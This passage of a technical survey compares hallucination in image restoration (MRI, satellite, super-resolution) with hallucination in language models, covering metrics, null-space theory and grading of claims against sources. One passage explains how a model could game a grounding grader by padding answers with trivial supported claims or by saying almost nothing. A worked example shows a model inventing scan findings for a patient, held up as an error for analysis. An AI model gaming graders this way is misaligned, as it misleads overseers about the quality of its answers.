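*Hallucination Score* (2025) proposes a way to measure whether a restoration contains a false object, which PSNR, LPIPS and MUSIQ do not measure. The researchers gave GPT-4o the low-resolution input, the restoration and the true image. They told it to look for added content that changes the meaning of the scene or looks jarringly wrong, such as a distorted face or garbled lettering, and to ignore blur. GPT-4o returned a score from 1 (severe hallucinations) to 5 (none) and a short reason. A restoration that replaced a framed portrait of a dog with another picture got a 1.

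Under the study's definition, content is always a hallucination if it could not plausibly have been present in the low-resolution input. Content that differs from the true image also counts, to the extent that a person would recognise it as anomalous. This definition is narrower than that of Jin and colleagues, whose Type II hallucinations look entirely reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that plausible false details may remain after they train the model, and in a medical scan those could be the most dangerous.

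To test GPT-4o's scores, 11 people rated 276 restorations from three diffusion models. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human rating was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-4o's scores were also about as far from the human average as individual raters' scores. This is weaker evidence than the correlation, because a grader who gave every picture a 3 would also be fairly close to the average.

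The researchers then compared the score with older measures on 12,000 restorations:

| Measure | Rank correlation with fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP features to the true image | 0.35 |
| Similarity of DINOv2 features to the true image | 0.33 |
| Squared error | 0.25 |
| LPIPS | 0.17 |
| MUSIQ | −0.23 |

CLIP and DINOv2 are neural networks trained on large collections of images, and their features are the numbers they use to represent a picture's content. The negative figure for MUSIQ means that pictures with higher quality scores tended to contain more hallucinations. Bicubic enlargement, which only interpolates between pixels, produces a blurry picture. It averaged 4.67 out of 5 on one test set because it added almost nothing, although its MUSIQ score was only 19.9.

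GPT-4o is expensive to run and hard to use directly as a training signal, so the researchers instead rewarded outputs whose features resembled those of the true image. They added a term based on MUSIQ to keep the pictures sharp. After 200 training steps with DINOv2 features, the hallucination score, which is higher when there are fewer visible mistakes in content, rose from 2.99 to 3.85 for SeeSR and from 2.54 to 3.74 for PASD, another diffusion model. LPIPS also improved for both, but errors in pixel values grew, with PSNR falling by 0.7 decibels for SeeSR and 1.0 for PASD.

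Variations on SeeSR's reward produced some instructive failures:

| Reward | PSNR | MUSIQ | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.68 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| DINOv2 features, last layer only | 24.66 | 31.7 | 4.25 |
| DINOv2 features, several layers | 23.51 | 62.5 | 3.91 |
| The same plus MUSIQ (the version chosen) | 23.02 | 70.3 | 3.85 |
| Squared error plus MUSIQ | 25.63 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

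With only the last layer, which represents the general content of a picture, the model reduced hallucination by producing blurry images. Using several layers preserved more detail. Most of the loss in PSNR came with the MUSIQ term.

The last row is the most worrying because that version hallucinated far more than the starting model, despite having a lower squared error and a much higher quality score. Someone who checked only PSNR and MUSIQ would have called it a clear improvement. Measuring accuracy and quality separately is therefore not enough to detect hallucination if the accuracy measure averages over the whole picture.

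### Whether accuracy fell and realism rose

The table gives results before and after training. Those for faces come from a test set called CelebA-Test and the others from RealSR.

| Study and model | Information used by the reward | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, no-reference labels | Output only | 25.15 → 22.55 | 0.292 → 0.330 | 69.1 → 70.2 |
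| Cai and colleagues, all eight measures | Output and true image | 25.15 → 25.23 | 0.292 → 0.283 | 69.1 → 69.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, DiT4SR with CLIP-IQA | Output only | not reported | 0.319 → 0.332 | 68.1 → 66.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, DiT4SR with defect map | Output only, after training on true images | not reported | 0.319 → 0.302 | 68.1 → 70.9 |
| Song and colleagues, C-FLUX | Output, input and true image | 24.42 → 24.68 | 0.338 → 0.320 | 68.7 → 71.7 |
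| *Hallucination Score*, SeeSR | Output and true image | 25.15 → 23.87 | 0.301 → 0.265 | 69.8 → 69.5 |
| *Hallucination Score*, PASD | Output and true image | 25.75 → 23.45 | 0.296 → 0.267 | 62.5 → 69.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, DiffBIR (faces) | Output and description, with penalties based on the true image | 25.44 → 26.33 | 0.381 → 0.345 | 74.5 → 74.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, OSEDiff (faces) | Output and description, with penalties based on the true image | 23.96 → 24.93 | 0.348 → 0.345 | 73.4 → 75.2 |

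Preference training did not always reduce accuracy. LPIPS worsened only in the two rows where neither the reward nor its training used true images. PSNR also fell for SeeSR and PASD, whose reward compared features and did not penalise errors in individual pixels.

The tradeoff between realism and accuracy cannot fully explain those losses, because perfect realism need not lower PSNR by more than 3 decibels. On a third set of photographs, DRealSR, bicubic enlargement reached a PSNR of 30.54, so a perfectly realistic method should be able to reach about 27.5. SeeSR and PASD both started near 28.1 but fell to 26.15 and 25.04 after training with DINOv2 features and MUSIQ. The calculation is approximate because the researchers averaged decibels across images, but the gap is large. The reward probably allowed shifts in colour or position that realism did not require.

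The evidence that realism improved is uneven. Cai and colleagues and *Hallucination Score* both included MUSIQ in the training signal, so a higher MUSIQ score there may show only that training raised a score it was designed to raise. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence with FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of two sets of images. FID fell from 45.5 to 42.6 for DiffBIR and from 65.1 to 44.4 for OSEDiff, so their outputs as a group became more like real photographs. Because PSNR improved as well, both models must have started some way from the best achievable curve.

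### What a language-model developer can use

Whether a text reward is output-only depends partly on the task. If a user supplies a document, the reward model can take both the document and the answer as input, but for a closed-book question it has no such evidence. A rater who doesn't look anything up also lacks it. The results with output-only rewards are a reason to expect problems when this evidence is missing.

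The labelling experiment by Cai and colleagues would be easy to repeat with text. A developer could generate several answers to each question and have raters choose between them twice, first seeing only the answers and then also seeing a checked reference answer. Training one copy of the model on each set of choices would show how much accuracy the model loses when raters can't see the reference. The test set would need its own reference answers.

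A developer could also build a text version of the defect map by replacing one sentence of a correct answer with a false one generated by a model, then training a reward model to find it. This would probably work less well than it does for pictures. A badly restored patch often has a strange texture that a network can detect without the original, but a wrong date looks like a right one, so the reward model would need a source to detect the error unless it had learned the date in training.

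These studies can predict only so much about chat models, because many of their rewards were automatic quality measures. Even where people made choices, automatic labels often outnumbered theirs. A measure such as CLIP-IQA has weaknesses that human raters may not share, and raters have others, such as their liking for confident answers. The failures of CLIP-IQA are therefore better evidence about automatic judges of text than about people.

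True answers are also easier to obtain in image restoration. *Hallucination Score* made 6,550 training pairs by degrading clean photographs, which needs no expert. A developer cannot produce correct answers to medical questions by degrading existing text, so someone has to know the answers or find them. Comparing an output with the truth is also harder for text. Two photographs with similar features usually show much the same scene, but "the scan shows a cyst" and "the scan shows no cyst" have opposite meanings and differ by only one word.

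## Checking an answer against its evidence

"The scan shows a cyst" and "the scan shows no cyst" are equally fluent, so an evaluator needs the scan report to tell which is right. Data consistency, the equivalent check in imaging, reliably catches some errors but cannot catch others. Checking text has different strengths and weaknesses, mainly because an answer, unlike an image, can leave things out.

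### How imaging enforces data consistency

Suppose that the forward operator is linear, meaning that the measurement of two images added together is the sum of their measurements. A matrix *A* can then represent it, and any image *x* splits into two parts:

*x* = *A*†*Ax* + (*I* − *A*†*A*)*x*

*I* is the matrix that leaves an image unchanged, and *A*† is the pseudoinverse of *A*, which undoes the measurement as far as possible. Without noise, *Ax* is the measurement *y*, so the readings determine the first part. The second part lies in the null space, so the readings contain no information about it.

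Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, built a restoration method on this split. A diffusion model proposes an image *x̄*, and the method replaces its first part with the one that the measurement dictates:

*x̂* = *A*†*y* + (*I* − *A*†*A*)*x̄*

Applying *A* to the result returns exactly *y*. The method makes this replacement at every denoising step, so the diffusion model can adapt its contribution to the fixed part. *ZeroSmooth* (2024), a paper on video generation, points out that the model therefore supplies only null-space detail.

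For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner records only their average, which is 5. The pseudoinverse gives both pixels the average, so the fixed part is (5, 5). If the diffusion model proposes (3, 9), which has an average of 6, the null-space part is each pixel's difference from 6, or (−3, 3). Adding this to (5, 5) gives (2, 8), which has the recorded average of 5.

If the model had proposed (9, 3), the same formula would have given (8, 2). The images (5, 5), (2, 8) and (8, 2) all reproduce the measurement. If the true image is (8, 2), an output of (2, 8) swaps the bright and dark pixels, and no comparison with the measurement can detect this. Data consistency ensures that invented detail has the right average, but it cannot rule out invented detail.

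Real readings contain noise, and the exact formula would copy that noise into the picture. Many methods therefore penalise disagreement with the readings instead of eliminating it, and accept any picture whose disagreement is no larger than the expected noise.

### Errors that the readings can and cannot reveal

In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020), Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues used the same split to sort errors. If the true two-pixel image is (8, 2) and a program returns (3, 9), the error is (−5, 7), which is the sum of an error in the average, (1, 1), and an error in the null space, (−6, 6). Enforcing data consistency removes only the error in the average, so the squared error falls only from 74 to 72.

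Some details leave a trace in the readings that is too faint to use. Suppose the scanner also recorded the difference between the two pixels, but multiplied by 0.01. Noise of 0.1 in that reading would then cause an error of 10 in the estimated difference. Bhadra and colleagues limit how much the calculation may amplify noise, and count every detail whose recovery would exceed that limit as part of a "generalized" null space.

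They then defined two hallucination maps. The measurement-space map compares the measurable part of a reconstruction with a stable estimate calculated directly from the readings, so a hospital could compute it for any patient. The null-space map compares the rest of the reconstruction with the true image, which a hospital does not have.

To test the maps, Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual readings. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 scans of adult brains and compared it with two methods that do not learn from earlier scans. On new adult scans, the U-Net made visibly smaller null-space errors than the other two and recovered fine structures that they smoothed away. On scans of children with epilepsy, made on different machines, the U-Net lost this advantage and produced false structures. Its prior described adult brains, and the readings contained no information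 that could correct it in the null space.

The simulation also included measurement errors, one of which produced a false structure in the output of all three methods. This structure did not appear in the null-space map because it came from the measurement and not from any prior. Bhadra and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, although it would mislead a doctor just as much.

### Why accuracy on similar images causes false detail

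A method can go wrong by learning its training images too well. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to pairs of images whose difference lies in or near the null space, also called the kernel. The paper describes a method that approximately recovers both images of such a pair as lacking "kernel awareness".

Suppose the two images are (8, 2) and (2, 8.02), with averages of 5 and 5.01. A method that recovers both must change its output by a distance of about 8.5 when the reading changes by 0.01. If the noise can reach 0.01, a patient whose true image is (8, 2) may produce a reading of 5.01, and the method would return (2, 8.02). It would then put a detail from the second image into the reconstruction of the first, because it reproduces the second so accurately.

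Ordinary training encourages this because it rewards accuracy on every training image, even when the images' readings are too similar to tell them apart. The resulting failures can occur without a designed attack. Gottschling and colleagues added random noise to a scan and passed it to an MRI network. A false dark area appeared with the worst of 100 noise patterns, the worst of 20 new ones, and a single pattern drawn without selection. In another test, a network trained on pictures of ellipses erased a bird and a logo, which were unlike anything in its training data. It also distorted the ellipse directly above them, a shape it had been trained on.

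Making a method less sensitive to noise does not prevent hallucination, because an output that barely changes cannot match two very different images. Iagaru and colleagues therefore conclude that adding noise to the training data, a common way to make a network more stable, does not protect against hallucination.

They also proved exactly when a false detail transfers. Let *x* be an image without the detail and *x′* the same image with it, and suppose that a method's outputs are realistic and consistent with the data. Some readings could come from either image, with different noise. An output close to *x′* for these readings must be far from *x*. The method hallucinates the detail on *x* exactly when its error on *x′* is no more than half the size of the detail for all the shared readings, and it returns *x′* itself for at least one of them. A researcher can therefore test for the problem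 using the known image *x′*, without knowing the true image of any patient.

The worst-case kernel size limits how large such errors can be. It is the greatest distance between two realistic images that could produce the same measurement, given the noise. If (2, 8) and (8, 2) were the only realistic images in the two-pixel example, it would be about 8.5. When a method's output is realistic and consistent with the data, its error can't exceed this distance. No method can guarantee an error below half of it, or about 4.2 in the example. The output (5, 5) is about 4.2 from both images, but like a blurred picture, it isn't realistic.

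### Tests on digits, scans and satellite photographs

Iagaru and colleagues first tested the theory on small pictures of handwritten digits. They shrank the pictures and trained three copies of a network to enlarge them, each with a different amount of noise. The copy trained without noise produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test pictures, even for the digits 1, 3 and 4, which the researchers had left out of its training. No two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same picture, so the worst-case kernel size was zero. With more noise, more pairs became indistinguishable and hallucinations increased, including one in which a 4 was reconstructed as a 9.

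No two brain scans in the fastMRI collection had readings close enough to form a natural pair. The researchers instead made 2,000 pairs by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, with one from another patient and removing any difference the readings would have revealed. They kept 1,686 after excluding unsuitable pairs. The larger of the U-Net's two errors on a pair was usually of the same order as the theoretical minimum but rarely as low. The network typically drew a ventricle that matched neither image.

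In the satellite tests, a diffusion model had to sharpen photographs fourfold, from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. Iagaru and colleagues replaced buildings in good condition with dilapidated ones and found that this barely affected the coarse image, so no program could tell the condition of the buildings from that image alone. Removing a group of houses, however, clearly changed the coarse image, and the part of the change that the image could not reveal only blurred the houses. If a data-consistent program shows houses there, an analyst can therefore trust that something similar exists.

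The researchers also cut the photographs into more than 160,000 small patches and searched automatically for different patches with almost the same coarse version. On these patches, the diffusion model's errors were close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that it was predicting something near the middle of the possibilities. Like the (5, 5) answer, such a prediction has smaller worst-case errors but is less sharp.

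These tests have practical limits. A finite collection rarely contains the two most different images that fit a measurement, so the calculated distance is usually too small. It can show that errors of a certain size are unavoidable but cannot rule out larger ones. The test that replaces one detail with another needs a known linear operator and a person to judge whether the altered image looks real.

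### Evaluating a detector with planted errors

Testing a hallucination detector requires images with known errors, and experts have trouble agreeing on where the errors are. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark hallucinated regions in 50 images. The experts' agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues therefore planted the errors themselves. They simulated poor scans from cheap, weak-magnet machines, using 1,450 brain images. A diffusion model then made three reconstructions of each image: an ordinary one, one with intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the measurement, and one with extrinsic hallucinations, which agree with the measurement but not with the true image. To make an extrinsic error, the program made a small patch less like the true image while keeping its predicted measurement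 the same. Two experts tried to identify the altered images and were right 50.5% of the time.

Inside the altered patches, the intrinsic errors disagreed with the measurement about seven times as much as the ordinary reconstruction did, while the extrinsic errors disagreed only half as much. Ranking the images by agreement with the measurement would therefore have placed those with extrinsic errors above the ordinary reconstruction, despite their false details.

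Common quality measures did little better. A measure's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated image as worse than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. LPIPS scored 0.51 on intrinsic errors and 0.50 on extrinsic ones. Kim and colleagues then trained a detector that sees only the reconstruction and the measurement:

| Test images | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|
| Planted errors that conflict with the measurement | 0.91 |
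| Planted errors that agree with the measurement | 0.77 |
| Outputs of three real restoration programs | 0.73 |

A score of 0.77 is surprisingly high for errors that cannot be detected from the measurement. The detector may have learned which structures are improbable, or it may have learned to recognize traces left by the program that planted the errors. Either explanation fits the lower score on real outputs. That lower score also shows why a detector must be tested on natural errors as well as planted ones.

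### Grading claims against a document

For text with a supplied source, a grader splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the document. Each claim gets one of three grades:

- supported, if the claim must be true when the document is true;
- contradicted, if the claim must be false when the document is true;
- absent, if the document leaves both possibilities open.

An absent claim in text corresponds to null-space detail in an image. The two-pixel measurement shows this, because a person could also describe that image in words, and their only evidence would be that the two pixels average 5.

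| Statement | Grade | Passes a consistency check? | Passes a groundedness check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two pixels add up to 10 | Supported | Yes | Yes |
| The left pixel is brighter | Absent | Yes | No |
| Both pixels are brighter than 5 | Contradicted | No | No |

Groundedness requires the evidence to support every claim, while data consistency requires only that no claim conflict with it. Image reconstruction cannot adopt the stricter rule because it must give every pixel a value. Even the pseudoinverse image, (5, 5), makes the two pixels equal, which the measurement does not establish. Bhadra and colleagues say that this image contains no hallucinations by their definition, since it uses no prior, but that it may still contain artefacts because it ignores the null space. A writer can follow the stricter rule by stopping after the first statement in the table.

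In another respect, groundedness is a weaker requirement than data consistency. A data-consistent image must reproduce all of the readings, whereas a grounded answer may use a single sentence of a long document and leave out everything else.

The detail-replacement test also works on text. The grader replaces a claim with its opposite and checks whether the document is still consistent with it. If the document is consistent with both versions, it doesn't contain the claim. This guards against the common mistake of accepting a claim because it sounds like something the document would contain.

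### What the text check lacks

Text has no forward operator, so the grader has to find the relevant passage and decide what follows from it. "No cyst larger than 5 mm" does not support "no cyst", but a hurried reader could easily think it does.

The null-space formula corrects an inconsistent image in one calculation without changing the rest of its content. Text has no such exact projection. Deleting unsupported words from an answer can create new errors. If a trial found that a drug helped patients under 40, removing "under 40" from a correct summary makes it false. A language model can rewrite the answer instead, but the revision also needs checking.

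Finally, text has no noise model. An imaging researcher who knows that the noise is always below ε also knows how much mismatch to accept. A text grader needs written rules to decide, for example, whether "about a centimetre" is an acceptable summary of "9 mm". More seriously, errors in a source have no known limit, since a document can be entirely wrong.

### A scan report and an answer

Suppose that a radiologist's report contains four sentences:

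> There is a 9 mm pineal cyst, unchanged since 2023. The ventricles are normal in size. There is no bleeding. Movement blurred the images of the temporal lobes.

The patient asks a language model what the scan found and whether another one is necessary. The model answers:

> The scan found a 9 mm pineal cyst that has not grown since 2023. The ventricles are slightly enlarged, but the temporal lobes are normal. Pineal cysts are usually harmless, so you do not need another scan.

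The answer contains seven claims:

| Claim | Relevant passage | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pineal cyst | "a 9 mm pineal cyst" | Supported |
| It measures 9 mm | "a 9 mm pineal cyst" | Supported |
| It has not grown since 2023 | "unchanged since 2023" | Supported |
| The ventricles are slightly enlarged | "normal in size" | Contradicted |
| The temporal lobes are normal | "Movement blurred the images" | Absent |
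| Pineal cysts are usually harmless | None | Absent |
| The patient does not need another scan | None | Absent |

Six of the seven claims pass a consistency check, but only three pass a groundedness check. The claim about the temporal lobes resembles the convincing tissue that replaced a cyst in the MRI experiments. The evidence doesn't cover the temporal lobes, and the model filled the gap with the most common finding.

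How finely an answer is divided into claims affects which errors a grader finds. A grader who gave each sentence a single grade would mark the second sentence as contradicted because of the ventricles, and might miss the problem with the temporal lobes.

A grounded revision would be:

> The scan found a 9 mm pineal cyst, unchanged since 2023. The ventricles are normal in size. Movement blurred the images of the temporal lobes. The report contains no recommendation about another scan.

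The last sentence answers the patient's second question by identifying a gap in the evidence. A grader must read the whole report to check this, because no single passage can show that something is missing.

### Evidence about sourced answers

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, introduced in December 2024, applies this kind of check to answers about long documents. Language models acting as judges first disqualify answers that do not adequately address the request, then decide whether the document fully supports the rest. The benchmark combines verdicts from different companies' models, because a model may favour answers from its own family.

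A system that searches the web must also choose its sources. According to IBM's *Can we trust the machines?*, the European Broadcasting Union found that nearly half of the answers that major AI assistants gave about current events misrepresented facts or fabricated citations. This shows that access to sources does not ensure faithful use of them. But the figure combines different failures, which a developer would need to check for separately by confirming that each cited source exists and comparing the answer with the source's text.

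Google has disputed a less favourable study of AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect real searches.

The last objection is partly valid. The benchmark was SimpleQA, for which OpenAI had people write questions that had a single indisputable answer and made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. An error rate on SimpleQA is therefore not an error rate for ordinary searches. But the questions went through two further rounds of quality checks, and using an AI grader does not by itself invalidate a result, since that depends on how often the grader is wrong.

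An answer can also be correct without being grounded. A system could match the reference answer to a SimpleQA question but link to a page that does not support it. An evaluation of search-based answers should therefore report one figure for correctness and another for whether the cited pages support the claims.

### Measuring the grader's errors

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are unsupported. A grader catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 supported claims, a false-alarm rate of 5%. It therefore flags 125 claims, or 12.5% of the total, when the true figure is 10%. More than a third of its flags are mistakes, and it misses 20 unsupported claims.

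A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the result is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. The correction recovers the overall rate but does not identify which flags are wrong.

Grader error matters more as models improve. If only 2% of the claims were unsupported, the same grader would report 6.5%, and about three quarters of its flags would be mistakes. A developer might then spend weeks correcting sentences that were already supported.

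A developer could measure the two error rates by adapting the method in *HalluGen*, starting with answers that specialists have confirmed as fully supported and planting errors in some of them. Changing "9 mm" to "12 mm" creates a contradiction, while adding "the cyst causes no symptoms" introduces a claim absent from the evidence. The developer should report the catch rate for each type separately, because a grader that spots contradictions well may still accept plausible additions. A sample of natural errors, labelled by at least two people, would show whether the results hold for real answers. If those people often disagree, the grading rules probably need more detail.

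### Answers that pass the check and still mislead

Even a perfect grader can approve a bad answer if the source is false. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI hallucinations, describes a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. A grader would mark a claim about the bees "supported" because the cited page does support it. Similarly, in the simulation by Bhadra and colleagues, every reconstruction method reproduced the same false structure when the readings were faulty. The remedy is to check the source itself, including who published it, what kind of page it is and whether independent sources agree.

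Selective quotation misleads by leaving things out. If the patient asked whether the scan was normal, a model could reply that the ventricles are normal in size and there is no bleeding. Both claims are supported, but the patient would not learn about the cyst. To catch this, the evaluator also has to list the facts that a good answer must include and check that each one appears.

Claims that are true but unsupported need separate treatment. The statement that pineal cysts are usually harmless is not in the radiologist's report, but a worried patient might want to know it. A developer could let the model include such statements if it marks them as general knowledge or finds another source for them. Grading truth and support separately makes this possible. A single score would treat useful background like an invented diagnosis, and it would also hide false claims that a bad source supports.

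A model can also learn to raise its score without giving better answers. Padding an answer with trivial supported claims raises the percentage of claims that are supported, just as it raises accuracy. Adding seven claims such as "the report mentions the ventricles" would raise the original answer's score from 43% to 71%. A model could also avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing, which is why FACTS Grounding disqualifies answers that do not address the request. Counting the unsupported claims in each answer removes the benefit of padding, and checking for a list of required facts penalises answers that say too little. If the model supports its claims with quotations, an ordinary text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. These precautions matter most when the grader's score becomes a training reward, because training then reinforces ways of exploiting whatever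 the grader misses.

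## Answering from memory: generation without a measurement

A grader can check an answer about a scan report against the report itself. In closed-book answering, the only input is the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each answer was a plausible date in the requested format, and the question contained nothing that could show it was wrong.

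It isn't obvious what corresponds to the measurement *y* when a model answers from memory. Two readings are plausible, and each goes with a different theory of why models hallucinate.

### No measurement, or a lossy record in the weights

If the question contains no measurement, it only selects a topic, and the model draws an answer from its prior. This would explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates that all looked reasonable. A program asked to reconstruct a brain image without any scanner readings would likewise produce a different but typical brain image each time.

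The idea that a model answers from memory without a measurement fails for famous people. A model that picked dates at random would get Einstein's birthday right about once in 365 attempts, but Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about such facts. The training text has supplied information about this particular case, which is what a measurement does, even if we describe the result as a prior that puts nearly all its probability on the right date. In imaging, the prior comes from other patients' scans and the measurement comes from the patient's own. Training text mixes the two, because it contains other people's birthdays and sometimes the one in question.

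In the lossy-record reading, the weights are the measurement. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into a limited number of weights, so the text corresponds to the true image *x*, training to the forward operator *A*, and the weights to *y*. Ted Chiang popularised this idea in a 2023 essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, an image file that has lost detail in compression. This reading explains why models recall often-repeated facts well and rare ones badly.

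Even if we treat a model's weights as a lossy record of its training text, nobody can check an answer against them as MRI researchers check an image against scanner readings, because no one can calculate which weights a particular answer should have produced. A developer who wants to know what the weights contain about a birthday has to run the model, and the result is another output from the same weights, not an independent check. This view also doesn't help with facts that were never in the training text.

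The no-measurement reading therefore fits facts missing from the training text, while the lossy-record reading fits facts that were in it.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied what they call arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts. Their example is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They contrast these with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work.

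The setting is favorable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source. The model writes without a prompt, so misleading questions cannot cause errors.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 training documents each contain a fact that appears in no other document. If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that it contains a fact missing from the other 999. The next document from the same source will therefore contain a new fact about 20% of the time. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

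A model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. About 20% of its statements must then be new, the same share as in the source. The model cannot distinguish the true new statements from the false ones, and for most kinds of arbitrary fact the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

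With at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / plausible false ones) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of documents. For a million documents, the last term is only 0.007. A further result shows that the bound can't be much higher, because nearly calibrated models can achieve a rate close to the share of facts seen once.

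This is close to the tradeoff in imaging. A model whose text perfectly matched the distribution of real text would be calibrated, so it would have to state unseen facts as often as people do, filling in details that its evidence does not determine. A model that only repeated training documents would avoid the resulting errors, but an observer with a list of those documents could soon recognise it because it would never produce anything new. The miscalibration term in the bound measures how much a model can reduce its errors by departing from real text. The comparison with Blau and Michaeli's theorem therefore works better for a pretrained model than for a preference-optimised one.

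Calibration is a weaker requirement than realism. A weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated but not much use. Kalai and Vempala's result shows that even this weaker requirement forces errors.

The bound also predicts more hallucination about some kinds of facts than others. If half of the posts about people's lunches contain facts that appear nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of its statements about lunches. Titles of research articles usually appear in many places, including reference lists and authors' web pages, so the bound gives no reason for a model to invent them, but models have done so. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which fits the lossy-record reading. They also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document supplied by the user, because a filter could compare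 the answer with the document and remove contradictions.

The most doubtful assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption would make scientific discovery almost impossible for a language model. They let some unseen statements, called the frontier, be true with probability between α and β. The expected ratio of true to false statements from the frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α and β are both one half, the model is expected to produce one discovery for every hallucination from the frontier.

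Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes that were first published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models made more correct proposals when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. A prior can therefore do better than chance on unseen facts when the subject has some structure, but what a stranger ate for lunch has very little.

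### Hallucination as failed classification

Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to models that answer questions and may reply that they don't know. They compare generating text with an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. In their hypothetical test, half of the items are valid outputs from real text and half are errors chosen at random.

Any language model can take this test. If there are *W* possible wrong outputs, a developer marks an item as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/*W*. Kalai and colleagues proved that

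error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid outputs / *W*) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's outputs above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Errors make up half of the test, so each of the *W* wrong outputs makes up 1/(2*W*) of it. The classifier accepts a wrong output only if the model gives it a probability above 1/*W*, which is twice its share of the test. The classifier can also reject valid outputs. If much real text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model's output must fall there equally often, and most of that output will be wrong because there are so few valid outputs.

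The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model is asked for an unknown person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and misclassifies the valid half of the test. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.73%.

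For arbitrary facts, the theory again gives a minimum error rate based on how many appear only once in the training data. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This approximation needs a great deal of data. For a perfectly calibrated model, the full formula gives a minimum error rate of only about 8% with a million training examples, but about 19% with a billion. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates that facts without repeated support lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

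Some errors that look like failures of memory have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1, which can be found from the question alone. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. False statements in the training text cause other errors. The bounds don't cover these because their derivation assumes perfect data.

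The lower bounds apply to calibrated models, so they do not prove that every system must hallucinate. A program could answer the questions stored in its database and reply "I don't know" to all others. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that some questions are unanswerable but a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage abstaining by rewarding guesses.

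### Testing the bound on films and biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models chose each item using only the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

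An error rate of 50% when every fact appears once does not contradict the bound, because miscalibration also increased. But it means a developer can't use the share of facts seen once as a direct estimate of the error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship between the two varied considerably with the model and the data.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one experiment, 27.65% of the facts appeared only once. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the smallest model less calibrated but reduced its hallucinations by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, while a copy trained without the repetition kept improving slightly.

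As the theory predicts, the model became more truthful partly by favouring a small set of familiar biographies, which made its output less like the source. But repetition was an unreliable remedy. It increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models when it came late, and they did better when it came at the start. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current chat models.

### Why limited memory favours confident errors

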